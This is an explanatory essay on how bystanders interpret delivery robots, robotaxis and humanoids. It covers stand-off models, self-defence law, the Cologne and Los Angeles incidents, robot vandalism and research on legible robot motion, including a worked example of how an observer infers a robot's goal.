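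Now suppose the person believes harmless robots always keep to their side. A harmless robot would then fail five times in a row only once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). After the same five rounds, the person would conclude that the robot is about ten times more likely to be hostile than harmless. They have reasoned correctly from a false belief about how harmless robots behave.

The model assumes that both parties choose at the same moment, that there are only two sides, and that neither party learns, stops or makes a gesture. Real people usually try something else after the second or third failure. The model also treats the choices in each round as independent, although in practice each party watches the other.

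Robots should sometimes give way. In the model, the robot does best to hold its side if the person switches more than half the time, and to always switch if the person switches less often than that. Someone in a wheelchair with no room to turn can't switch at all, so a robot that held its side would block them for as long as it stayed there.

Siebinga (2024) simulated the same kind of stand-off in more detail in *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa*. Two virtual pedestrians approach each other on a pavement 2.5 metres wide. Each has a plan for its own path and a set of probabilities for where the other will go, and replans when the risk of coming too close passes a threshold. They need about half a second to notice a change in the other's movement. Siebinga counted a "sidewalk salsa" whenever both changed sides at least twice.

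When two identical pedestrians started in the middle of the pavement, there were six salsas in 100 runs. There were none when the pedestrians started ten centimetres to either side of the middle, or when one tolerated less risk than the other. A small difference between the pedestrians was enough to determine which side each took. Something similar happens in the simple model when the robot keeps to its side.

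Expectations mattered even more. When both pedestrians expected people to pass on the same side, there were three salsas. When their expectations conflicted, there were 26, and 25 of the 100 runs ended in a collision. Siebinga links these expectations to the side of the road people drive on. A robot with software from a right-driving country might therefore have more salsas on a British pavement, though the simulation contained no robots.

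Nobody has checked this model against real stand-offs, because hardly anyone has managed to record one. Siebinga found none in published data on how pedestrians move, and mentions a researcher who tried to produce them in a laboratory and failed. Long stand-offs are therefore probably rare between people. They may be more common with robots, many of which can't wave someone through or say "After you!" as people can. Siebinga suspects that the simulated pedestrians collided so often because they couldn't do this either.

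### When the law allows self-defence

Someone who pushes or kicks a robot out of fear may have to pay for the damage, and whether they do can depend on how reasonable the fear was. Froomkin and Colangelo (2015) examine this question for American law in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*. One example is how hard a person may shove an office robot that has rolled over their foot.

*Self-defense against overflying drones*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises an early draft of an argument about self-defence against robots. The ordinary rules apply, so a person who reasonably fears harm from a robot may respond in proportion to that harm. Because the law treats robots as property, a person may use more force against a robot than against a human who posed the same threat.

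The law can treat a mistaken fear as reasonable. The average person can't tell what an unfamiliar robot can do, and has to decide quickly how to respond. Froomkin and Colangelo therefore expect courts to treat a good deal of overreaction as reasonable for as long as people remain unsure how dangerous robots are. On this view, someone who feels threatened by a robot that is only waiting for them to move, and kicks it, could still be within the law.

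The amount of force that is reasonable depends on what is at risk. People may use the most force when they fear for their own safety or someone else's. When only property is at risk, they may not do more damage than the property is worth, with some margin for hasty decisions. Wrecking a $5,000 robot to save a $200 bicycle would normally be unreasonable.

Froomkin and Colangelo also point out that if courts went by how valuable a robot looked, manufacturers would have a reason to make cheap robots look expensive.

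Privacy is more difficult, because the victim can't know what will happen to a recording, and a drone will be gone long before a court can act. Froomkin and Colangelo conclude that people should have a fairly broad right to act against machines that may be spying on them. Ryan Calo, a law scholar at the University of Washington, takes a narrower view in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*. He says that tort law generally "frowns on self-help", and that a person would probably need to face a physical threat to themselves, somebody else or perhaps their property to justify it. If Calo is right, someone who smashes a delivery robot's camera because it might be filming them would probably have to pay for the damage.

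There is little case law to settle the disagreement. In 2014 New Jersey police arrested a man who had fired a shotgun at a drone, and he faced charges of criminal mischief and possessing a weapon for an unlawful purpose. In Joe v. McBay, a later case, a California small-claims judge found that a man had acted unreasonably in having his son shoot down a neighbour's drone, whether or not the drone was over the man's own land. On Froomkin and Colangelo's account, location should matter, because without a trespass there may be no intrusion to resist.

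Both cases involved aircraft, and a small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts. No court seems to have decided yet what a frightened pedestrian may do to a robot on the pavement. Someone hit by a robot, like the woman in Philadelphia, would presumably have a stronger case than someone who only thought it was following them.

To reduce people's uncertainty about robots, Froomkin and Colangelo propose a ban on armed robots, along with lights, registration numbers and markings that show, for instance, whether a robot carries a camera. A person who could see that a robot was harmless would have less reason to fear it and less of a legal excuse for attacking it. But if even a few owners falsely declared their robots harmless, people could reasonably distrust the rest, so Froomkin and Colangelo would punish a false declaration about as severely as a faked licence plate.

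### Uncrewed military systems

Armed forces can also misread each other's machines, with far more at stake. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, which gave the other side one more thing to interpret. The report warns that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. A pedestrian and a robot have a similar problem when neither can tell that the other is giving way. A wargame can show that a route to escalation is possible and how players reason along the way, but not how likely that route is in a real crisis, because the designers choose the scenario and the rules. RAND calls the report exploratory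 and recommends more games. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. It adds little about how one side comes to misread the other, because it examined how well the vehicles fight and its results depend partly on the combat statistics that the researchers wrote into the game.

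## When is the suspicion justified?

A bystander can be right to suspect a machine, because someone may be using it to do harm. Shortly before midnight on 10 October 2026, a humanoid robot came up behind a 16-year-old girl outside a fast-food restaurant in Cologne. The police say it grabbed her buttocks and made thrusting movements against her while its 16-year-old owner and a 19-year-old companion livestreamed the scene with commentary.

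### The robot in Cologne

The girl was with two friends, aged 17 and 18. She screamed and moved away, according to Daily Voice's *Robot Gropes Teen Girl Outside Restaurant In Livestreamed Incident* (2026). Officers found the two suspects nearby and the robot in the boot of a Volkswagen, and seized the robot and the suspects' phones. ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026) describes the robot as about 120 centimetres tall and wearing a white vest, a gold chain, sunglasses and what looked like a fake moustache. By 14 October neither suspect faced charges, and investigators were still trying to find out whether anyone had deliberately controlled the robot, according to CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* (2026).

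One of the streamers posted a short clip on TikTok and said the robot had dodged a man and accidentally walked into a young woman. Serve's account of the West Hollywood collision was similar, and it was believable. But according to *Ermittlungen in Köln* (Knauth, 2026), a German report based on news agency material, longer videos show the Cologne robot miming masturbation and sex after the collision. Dodging a pedestrian doesn't explain those gestures. The manufacturer advertises that the robot acts by itself, but also that owners can teach it movements by demonstrating them.

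*There's Nothing Mysterious or Unusual About the Viral German Sexual Harassment Robot* (Koebler, 2026) identifies the machine as a Unitree R1, which anyone can buy for about $5,000. Its owner and his friends had already spent at least a few weeks filming people's reactions as it thrust, danced and walked into shops. So even if the software determined when the robot thrust that night, the people who took it out had good reason to expect the gesture. A better sensor might have prevented the collision, but not the thrusting. On this evidence, a passer-by who blamed the whole episode on a malfunction would have been wrong.

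Koebler argues that the police were wrong to present the robot as a mystery, because men have been using technology to harass women on livestreams for years. A police spokesman had called the case "new territory" and said investigators were examining whether the movements were preprogrammed or controlled in real time. Koebler is probably right about the purpose, but the police still need to know how the robot was controlled. There were two suspects, and the person who programmed a movement may not be the person who triggered it. Knauth reports that who was steering the robot could decide the case.

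In videos that ABC News describes, one of the young men repeatedly shouts at the robot and pulls it back after it makes sexual gestures, and people nearby laugh. The joke is that the robot is a badly behaved friend with desires of its own. Anyone who goes along with the joke blames the robot, which takes the blame off whoever was controlling it.

The girl in Cologne and the woman in Macau both had a small Unitree humanoid come up behind them at night. If the accounts are right, one robot was waiting for room to pass and the other was part of a sexual prank. They could not have distinguished the two from the approach alone, but they could have recognised the prank from the touching, the gestures and the two people filming. Someone who has to judge a robot quickly may learn more from looking for the people with it than from watching how it moves, though this won't help if the operator is controlling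 it from elsewhere.

### Burning robotaxis in Los Angeles

People can also object to a machine that nobody is aiming at them. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a group attacked a row of parked driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google. They smashed the windows, slashed the tyres, painted anti-ICE slogans on the cars and set them on fire (de Guzman and Sutherland, 2025, *Why Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles*). Waymo counted at least six damaged cars and stopped its service downtown.

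The cars were parked, so a misunderstood swerve or stop can't explain that attack. De Guzman and Sutherland list other explanations. The Wall Street Journal reported that part of the aim was to block traffic, an old protest tactic. Some people on social media said protesters saw the cars as part of a police surveillance state. The cars may also have been a symbol. The labour and climate organiser Elise Joshi wrote that Waymo has "no human element" and that politicians use it as an excuse to cut public transport.

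The last possibility is that people vandalized the Waymo vehicles because they happened to be there. Mathews (2025), in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*, notes that people also wrecked some Lime electric scooters, and that it was unclear whether they had singled out either company.

The suspicion of surveillance has some basis. Waymo's cars film in every direction, and two months before the fires, 404 Media reported that the Los Angeles police had obtained footage from one of them for a hit-and-run investigation. Bloomberg had reported in 2023 that police were increasingly seeking video evidence from self-driving cars. Waymo told Bloomberg that it carefully reviews each request to make sure it is lawful.

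So it was reasonable to believe that a Waymo car's video could end up with the police. It doesn't follow that the people who lit the fires believed this or cared about it. A hit-and-run is also very different from an immigration raid.

None of these explanations comes from anyone who admitted taking part. Joshi was commenting online, and de Guzman and Sutherland don't suggest that she was involved. The closest thing to testimony from participants is the paint on the cars, which was about ICE. That fits symbolism, but it also fits a crowd that wanted something large to write on. The scooters count somewhat against surveillance as the whole explanation, because they don't have the cars' rooftop cameras, but they don't count against obstruction or opportunity.

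One way to separate targeting from opportunity would be to compare the share of Waymos among the burnt cars with their share among all the cars parked on those streets. If one parked car in ten was a Waymo and nearly every burnt car was, opportunity would be a poor explanation. Neither article gives the share of parked cars that were Waymos. Different people in the crowd may also have had different reasons.

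In January 2026, a man in San Francisco stopped in front of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers, punched its windows and tried to lift it. He shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot, according to Global Community Weekly's *Trapped! Inside a Self-Driving Car During an Anti-Robot Attack* (2026), which reposts a New York Times report. A human driver would have driven off, but the passengers were stuck. The man seems to have understood what the car was for. He objected to people paying for it, which he was entitled to do, but nothing about Waymo could justify threatening to kill three strangers.

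### Politics or ordinary vandalism?

Researchers who study how people interact with robots have mostly treated attacks on robots as senseless or immoral, and have looked to better design or user education for remedies. *Robot Vandalism* (2026), a paper from the field's main annual conference, argues that this view is incomplete because some attacks are ideological or political, and people use them to express a view or to gain something in a wider struggle. It draws on sociological theories of vandalism and examines the Los Angeles fires, a 2017 attack on a Knightscope K5 security robot in San Francisco, and the 2015 destruction of the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT in Philadelphia.

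A group of angry protesters covered a K5 patrol robot with a tarpaulin, pushed it over and smeared it with barbecue sauce, according to a WIRED article quoted in Slashdot's *Should We Be Allowed To Kick Robots?*. The tarpaulin would make sense if they objected to being watched, but the sauce looks more like ridicule. Earlier the same year, a drunk man had attacked another K5 in a car park in Mountain View, with no obvious political motive. Both robots were the same model, so we can't infer people's reasons for attacking a robot from its model.

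Suspicion is harder to justify in the case of hitchBOT. The robot depended on strangers for lifts, and its journey was meant to test how generous people would be to it. It had already crossed Canada, Germany and the Netherlands when somebody in Philadelphia tore off its head. It wasn't guarding property or doing anyone's job. The attacker may still have meant the act as a comment on technology, but without a statement from them, that is guesswork.

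An attack can express an attitude even if the attacker knows that the robot feels nothing. Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) gives the example of someone who treats "male" robots well and "female" ones badly, which looks sexist even though the robots are machines. *Violence against robots*, an encyclopedia article, distinguishes attacks on the owner's property from attacks on the robot as if it were an individual. Burning a Waymo car to hurt the company would be the first kind, and the attacker needn't have any belief about what the car wants.

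Donald Hantula, a psychologist at Temple University, has a less political explanation. He told the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn that there is a baseline amount of vandalism whatever the target, and that delivery robots are "the new cool thing on the block". Without them, the same people would be damaging bus stops and street signs. Within three weeks of the robots' arrival in the city, people had sat on them, covered them in graffiti and kicked one over. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that someone wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on one, which seems more like a dare than a political statement.

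If Hantula is right that the total amount of damage stays the same, damage to bus stops should fall a little where robots arrive. City repair records could show whether it does. The idea is less convincing for people who seek out one kind of machine, such as the man who, Mathews reports, chased several self-driving taxis around San Francisco with a hatchet.

Ryan Calo thinks that robotaxis attract violence partly because they don't resemble people. He said this before the June fires, about earlier attacks, in a radio story summarised in Tech Policy Lab's *Waymos’ lack of humanity may help rationalize violence, Co-Director says* (2025). He called the cars "more thrilling to vandalize than a mailbox" and said he couldn't see the same thing happening to something that felt more like a person. HitchBOT, which had a head and was decapitated, is a counterexample.

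In experiments for a doctoral dissertation at Temple, Lindsay Ouellette compared two reasons for kicking a delivery robot. Either the robot seemed to deserve it, because it was malfunctioning or in the way, or there was a $100 reward. Ouellette expected the malfunction to matter more, but the money did. People were also about as willing to harm a robot with humanlike features as one without them. Calo could reply that a pair of eyes doesn't make a box seem like a person, and Hantula's own advice is to leave delivery robots as "rectangles on wheels".

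The $100 result is a reason not to assume that anyone who kicks a robot is angry with it. Online attention may be a similar reward. But an experimenter who offers money for a kick also gives permission for it, which people on the street don't have. As Billy Penn describes the experiments, they compared money with annoyance at the robot, not with anger at its owner, so they don't test the main claim of *Robot Vandalism*.

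### A test for telling misreading from grievance

Bu and colleagues suggest that by the time someone hugs or kicks a robot, they have already formed a view of why it is there. That can't be true of every kick, since the woman in Philadelphia kicked by reflex. When someone does have such a view, it helps to sort the cases by asking whether they would still object if they knew the machine's goal, who was operating it and what happened to its data.

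If the objection would disappear once the person understood the machine, it rested on a misreading that clearer signals could have prevented. If it would remain, the person has a grievance against the operator or the deployer, and better signals won't resolve it because they can only change what people believe about the machine. In Cologne, knowing who had brought the robot and where the video was going would have made the objection stronger.

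Information can also create objections. Suppose 1,000 people pass a delivery robot and 100 of them object to it. All 1,000 are then told everything about the robot, and 60 of the 100 change their minds. But 45 of the other 900, or 5%, now object because they have learned that the company may give the robot's video to the police. The total falls only from 100 to 85, and it would rise if more than about 7% of the 900 reacted this way. A company that wants to minimise complaints therefore has a reason to explain its robot's movements but not to mention its cameras.

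The test has limits. People may be wrong about how they would react, so it is better to tell them the facts and then ask. They also have to believe what they are told, and a company can change its data policy next year. An objection can also survive the test without being reasonable, since someone who simply loathes robots would object whatever the facts were.

Job loss is the clearest grievance. A taxi driver who watches a Waymo go by knows that it does the work he is paid for. Wilkins, in *Self-Driving Taxis Poised for Vicious Backlash*, describes an analysis of more than 4,600 survey responses in which about 85% of people expected driverless cars to lead to job losses. About 70% thought the cars were a bad idea for society or were unsure. Wilkins takes this to mean that hardly anyone supports them, but it leaves about 30%, and the 70% includes people who were unsure rather than opposed.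 People can also expect job losses and still want the cars.

Some objections are about both safety and jobs. Tom Mari, who leads a Boston branch of the Teamsters union, said driverless vehicles threaten both public safety and drivers' livelihoods, and serve only "out-of-state big tech billionaires". Evidence could change someone's mind about safety, since de Guzman and Sutherland mention studies suggesting that self-driving cars are probably safer than most human drivers. But it wouldn't address the concern about livelihoods, because a safer robotaxi is, if anything, a bigger threat to drivers' jobs.

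Worries about surveillance divide in a similar way. An explanation of why a delivery robot stopped might calm someone who thinks it stopped to film them, but not someone who objects that the police can obtain the video. Chris Gilliard, a fellow at the Social Science Research Council, called self-driving cars "essentially surveillance cameras on wheels" and argued that people who aren't suspected of anything should be able to go about their day unwatched. Waymo's promise to check that each request for footage is lawful doesn't address his objection to filming people who aren't suspects. Deleting footage quickly might, though police would then have less of it for investigating hit-and-runs. The privacy worries at Astor Place were partly of this kind, since the bins were recording.

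Clearer robot behaviour can solve part of the problem of blocked pavements. If Mark Chaney had been able to tell which side the robot in West Hollywood was heading for, he might have taken the other and avoided the collision. Ouellette points out that slow walkers and people looking at their phones used to cause the same sort of irritation, so some of it has little to do with robots. But when a robot stops on the only ramp, a wheelchair user still can't use it, even if they know why the robot stopped.

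## How can a robot move so that its goal is clear?

A delivery robot can usually reach the same door by several paths, and some reveal its destination sooner than others. Planning software typically picks a short, smooth path, which is predictable but does not always make the robot's goal clear early on.

The roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished legible from predictable movement in 2013, and argued that making a movement more legible can make it less predictable. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) develops the argument. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer can work out the goal from the movement. Suppose two bottles stand close together and a robot's hand reaches straight for the one on the right. Anyone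 who knows the goal will expect this movement, but nobody else can tell which bottle the robot is reaching for until late in the reach. If the hand swings out to the right first, the movement is less predictable, but the right-hand bottle becomes the obvious target.

Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting. People scrawl in a diary but write more carefully in a note for somebody else. The conflict disappears when only one goal fits the movement, because the expected path also reveals the goal.

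### How an observer infers a goal

To plan a legible path, the software needs a model of what an observer will conclude from each part of it. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect an agent to act efficiently, so observers favour the goal that the path so far serves best. Suppose the robot started at *S* and is now at *Q*. Let *C* be the cost of the path so far, and let *V*(*Q*) and *V*(*S*) be the lowest possible costs of reaching a goal *G* from *Q* and from *S*. The probability that the observer gives to *G* is then proportional to

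P(*G*) × exp(−[*C* + *V*(*Q*) − *V*(*S*)])

P(*G*) is the prior, or how likely the observer thought *G* was before the robot moved. The part in square brackets is the detour the robot has made if it is going to *G*. A robot that has headed straight for *G* has made no detour, so *G* keeps its full weight. Each unit of detour divides the weight by about 2.7, so wasteful paths are unlikely but not impossible. Dividing a goal's weight by the total for all the goals gives that goal's probability.

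The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, *G*\*, over a trip that lasts a time *T*:

legibility = ∫ P(*G*\* | path up to *t*) (*T* − *t*) d*t* / ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*

The factor *T* − *t* gives more weight to early understanding, so the first half of the trip accounts for three-quarters of the score and the last quarter for only about 6%. The software starts with the most efficient path and changes it little by little to raise the score. This process produces the swing to the right, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate.

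### A robot, a door and a suspicious person

Suppose a robot at (0, 0) is heading for a door at (1, 6), with distances in metres. A person standing at (−1, 6) wonders whether the robot is going to the door or coming for them. Paths are compared by length, and shorter is better. The door and the person are both 6.08 metres from the robot's starting point.

If the robot takes the direct path, it is at (0.5, 3) halfway along, after 3.04 metres. It has made no detour on the way to the door, so the door's weight is 1. The person is still 3.35 metres away, so if the robot were coming for them, its whole trip would be 3.04 + 3.35 = 6.40 metres (before rounding), a detour of 0.31 metres. That gives the person a weight of exp(−0.31) = 0.73. If both destinations seemed equally likely at first, the probability of the door is now

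1 / (1 + 0.73) ≈ 58%

If the robot swings out through (1.5, 3) instead, its detour is 0.31 metres if it is going to the door, compared with 1.18 metres if it is going to the person. The weights are 0.73 and 0.31, so the door's probability rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.31), or 70%. The robot's path is 5% longer.

Now suppose the person starts out 80% sure that the robot is coming for them, perhaps because of a video they have seen. Multiplying the weights by the priors gives

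direct path: (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.73) ≈ 25%

wider path: (0.2 × 0.73) / (0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.31) ≈ 37%

The wider path helps, but the person still thinks the robot is probably coming for them. Larger detours bring diminishing returns:

| Point the robot passes through | Extra distance | Probability of the door, even priors | Probability of the door, suspicious person |
|---|---|---|---|
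| (0.5, 3) | none | 58% | 25% |
| (1.5, 3) | 5% | 70% | 37% |
| (1.91, 3) | 10% | 74% | 42% |
| (2.97, 3) | 28% | 80% | 50% |

The robot would have to swing out by almost three metres just to make the suspicious person undecided. The door and the person are two metres apart, so one can never be more than two metres further from the robot than the other. Whatever path the robot takes, its movement therefore can't favour the door by more than exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. At that limit, the suspicious person would be 65% sure that the robot was heading for the door. Someone who started out more than 88% sure that the robot was coming for them would never think the door more likely.

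The model underestimates the observer's certainty at the very end, since a real observer would see the robot go through the door. The figures also depend on how sharply people distinguish efficient paths from wasteful ones, which the example fixes by measuring cost in metres. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) divides the cost by a number *λ* that represents inattention. *λ* is large for someone who is texting and hardly notices what the robot does. The calculations above use *λ* = 1. With *λ* = 0.5, the path through (1.5, 3) brings the suspicious person to 58%, so the detour changes their mind. With *λ* = 2, it brings them to only 28%. Motion alone may therefore fail to overcome suspicion, especially in someone who is barely watching, though it could sway an attentive person with milder doubts.

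### How much exaggeration is too much?

A wilder swing always gets a higher legibility score under the formula, so without a limit the software will keep making the path stranger. But real observers eventually stop asking which goal the robot is heading for and start to think it is broken or doing something else. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be and let the software raise the legibility score only within that limit. They call the permitted paths a "trust region".

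To find a good limit, the researchers showed online participants a dot moving slowly towards one of two goals and asked them to stop the video as soon as they knew which. Each of the 297 people whose answers counted saw one of seven paths, from the most efficient to a very exaggerated one. Scores rose as the researchers relaxed the limit up to 40 (in units based on squared speed, not metres), then levelled off. The researchers had expected scores to fall again beyond some point, but found no significant drop even at 320.

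The reason may be that people watching the most exaggerated path either guessed at once or waited until the end, so any confusion in between did not affect the score. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a path and then had to guess the dot's goal. They were less confident about the path with a limit of 320 than about the one with a limit of 40, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. A bystander who thinks a robot is heading for neither of the obvious places may conclude that it is coming toward them.

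### Do people understand legible motion sooner?

An earlier experiment tested whether legible and predictable motion differ to viewers. The researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants stopped the video when they thought they knew the target, and got a higher score the earlier they guessed correctly. They averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The difference was real but accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

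Other participants imagined how the hand would move to a known target, then rated how well the video matched what they had imagined. Overall, the predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on a 7-point scale, but for HERB the legible path matched expectations at least as well. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected HERB to do and got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big and would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time.

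This is a problem for the theory, because the software needs an accurate model of what people consider efficient before it can depart from that in a helpful way. The problem is probably bigger on the street, where many people have never seen a delivery robot and don't know whether one can climb a kerb or turn on the spot.

In 2015 the same group tested legible motion in a shared task. For *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch ingredients of the same colour. Each participant worked with legible motion, predictable motion and motion planned only to reach the cup without hitting anything. For the last kind, the researchers generated a few paths and chose the least legible.

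When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. Seventeen of the 18 participants were faster, and 12 preferred the legible version overall. But the whole task did not take significantly less time, partly because some participants looked back at the robot to check their guess.

Participants felt equally safe with legible and predictable motion. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a small difference, though. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion made people feel safer or more comfortable, or increased their trust. Still, a person can know which cup a robot is reaching for without feeling afraid of it or reassured by it.

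Participants came closer to reading the erratic motion as hostile. One said that the robot "tricked me", and another that it seemed to have a mind of its own "along with its own agenda". The software had only searched for any path that avoided a collision. These participants were mostly relaxed, and complained mainly that they couldn't coordinate with the robot, not that it frightened them. But they had agreed to work with it in a laboratory, so a stranger who saw the arm move the same way might be less relaxed.

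Predictable motion was much less likely to cause this kind of confusion than erratic motion, and legible motion reduced it further, but by less. If a company's robots move jerkily, making them move smoothly and directly may be more urgent than making their motion legible.

### What the observer can see

The original legibility score assumes an observer who sees everything, but people on a pavement have a limited view. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016), Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa instead calculate the path's efficiency as it appears in the observer's two-dimensional view of the scene. If one bottle is behind another from where the observer sits, an arm that swings towards the far bottle hardly seems to move sideways. But the far bottle appears higher in the observer's view, so an arm that rises first makes the target clearer.

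In a test with a simulated robot arm and 278 responses, people guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time when the software planned for their viewpoint, and 20% when it assumed an observer who sees everything. That is a large improvement, but 44% is still poor. If there were only two candidate objects, as in the paper's other examples, random guessing would have been right more often than people were with either path. A movement that is clear from one side can evidently be misleading from another. A wheeled robot has even fewer options than an arm, since it can't move upward to make its goal clearer.

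Obstacles are easier to handle. Exaggerating a movement that people can't see is wasted effort, so the robot should go straight while it is hidden and exaggerate its path where people can see it. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested a path that passed a small window in the obstacle, where observers could glimpse the robot partway. The 94 participants scored higher with this path than with one planned as if the obstacle weren't there, though they did about equally well with both once the robot had come out from behind it.

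A bystander who isn't watching can miss part of a robot's path, just as one whose view is blocked can. Someone who looks up halfway through the robot's approach has missed the first half, which makes up three-quarters of the original score.

### "Is it coming to me?"

In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022), Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni ask a question much closer to the bystander's. They had 300 people watch videos of a robot waiter from five seats around a restaurant table and use a slider to show continuously whether they thought it was coming to their table or another. The researchers had planned some paths for an observer who sees everything and others for a particular seat. For the latter, the planning software ignored movements outside a 120-degree field of view and gave the most weight to those near the middle of it.

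The personalised paths helped people with a poor view. From the worst seat, viewers could see the robot's approach to their own table for 25% of the trip on the standard path and 43% on the personalised one. With the personalised path, they were also sure of the right answer for longer at the end. People who could already see most of the room gained little, and some did worse.

When the robot was coming to the viewer's own table, three of the five personalised paths also caused more moments of confusion, in which viewers who had made up their minds became unsure again. From one seat, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.81 per trip. Taylor and colleagues suspect that sharp turns in the paths were the cause. The robot was always nearer to the viewer's table than to the other, so its goal was clear by the formula, but a sudden change of direction made people think it would pass them. When the researchers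 asked how they had decided, 158 participants mentioned the direction of movement and 63 the distance from the tables. Many also wanted the robot to look where it was going.

The worked example has the same weakness. To get from (1.5, 3) to the door, the robot has to turn 36° left, towards the side where the person is standing. The formula measures distance, so the turn barely affects the result, but the person sees a robot that was heading away from them turn back towards them. A gentle curve would probably be better than a corner, and a planner that accounted for heading might produce a curve.

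A path that suits one observer can also be less clear to others. In the restaurant, viewers often understood a path less well when the software had planned it for somebody else at the same table. Suppose that a second person is standing at (3, 6), on the far side of the door from the first. The point (1.5, 3) is on the straight line from the robot to them. If they start out thinking the robot is equally likely to be going to the door or coming for them, the direct path raises the probability they give the door to 56%, but the wider path lowers it to 42%. The wider path that reassures the first person could therefore alarm the second, who would think the robot was probably coming for them.

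With a person on each side, the straight path may be the best compromise. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed the same thing with three goals in a row. If the robot exaggerates its path to the middle goal, it looks as if it is heading for one of the others.

### Which side will it pass on?

People walking towards a robot want to know which side it will pass on, and may not care where it will end up. Goyal and colleagues compared these two kinds of information in a laboratory corridor two metres wide, where 45 people walked back and forth putting stickers on boards while a robot came the other way. The robot ran five programs in turn. One was designed to avoid collisions but not to signal anything, another made the robot's destination clear, and a third steered early towards a side picked at random. The last two also signalled a passing side, but adjusted it to what the person was doing.

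Participants rated the two programs that adjusted the side as most competent, at 5.75 and 5.66 out of 9. The program that signalled a random side and the one that gave no signal both scored 5.05, and the one that made its destination clear scored 4.62. With the three programs that signalled a side, the person and the robot were on course to pass comfortably an average of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds before their closest encounter, compared with only 0.3 seconds with no signal and 0.1 with a clear destination.

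Making the robot's destination clear did not help here, because a robot in a corridor is obviously going to the other end. That might explain why participants rated all five programs about equally on whether they could tell "where the robot wants to go". The most direct way to the other end leads straight at anyone coming towards the robot, and participants complained that the version meant to make its destination clear took the same path as they did and ignored where they were.

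A robot that adjusts its side has to predict the person correctly, which Serve's robot apparently failed to do with Mark Chaney. In the simple model of two parties who keep switching sides, the robot did better by holding its side. The corridor results are consistent with this, because both adaptive programs showed a side early enough for people to respond. When the robot picked a side at random and kept it throughout the encounter, early agreement was about as common as with one of the adaptive programs, though people liked it less.

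Goyal and colleagues then had 45 other people walk the corridor while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They rated the programs about the same, but settled on a side earlier when the robot signalled one (1.8 or 2.4 seconds before they were closest to it, compared with 0.8 seconds when it gave no signal). They seem to have responded to the robot's movement without forming a clear opinion of it. This is encouraging for distracted pedestrians, but the participants knew a robot was coming and met it head-on.

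The effect on unease is less certain. Participants in the first experiment rated their discomfort at 2.3 out of 9 with the adaptive program they found more comfortable, 3.1 when the robot's destination was clear, and 2.5 when it gave no signal. The rating for no signal did not differ significantly from either of the others. The robot moved at only about a third of a metre per second, and most participants were young people from a university. Even with the best program, the robot did only 23% of the work of avoiding a collision and left the rest to people.

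### Crowds and learned movement

Goyal and colleagues tested one pedestrian at a time and are now preparing to try their system among crowds in a university building. A robot can, in principle, plan for several observers at once. *Through the Clutter* (2024) mentions a method by Faria and colleagues that looks for the best movement for a whole group. But a movement that is clear to the group on average can still look to one person as if the robot is coming straight at them, and planning for the person with the worst view may make the path less clear to everyone else.

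*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to plan a robot's path when several observers each see only part of the area. The robot may need to hide its goal from some of them, such as opponents in a military operation. For those observers, the software maximises "illegibility", defined as 1 minus the legibility score. The robot can keep out of sight, leave several goals equally likely or move towards a decoy. The observers stay in place, so the work doesn't yet deal with a moving crowd.

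A reassuring path is only limited evidence that a robot is harmless, because it could be a decoy. In the worked example, a robot heading for the person could first swing out through (1.5, 3), leading an observer with even priors to assign a 70% probability to the door as its goal, and then turn towards the person. Its path would be only 19% longer than the direct one. Operators with bad intentions can make their robots move like harmless ones, and if they did so often, people would have good reason to stop trusting those movements.

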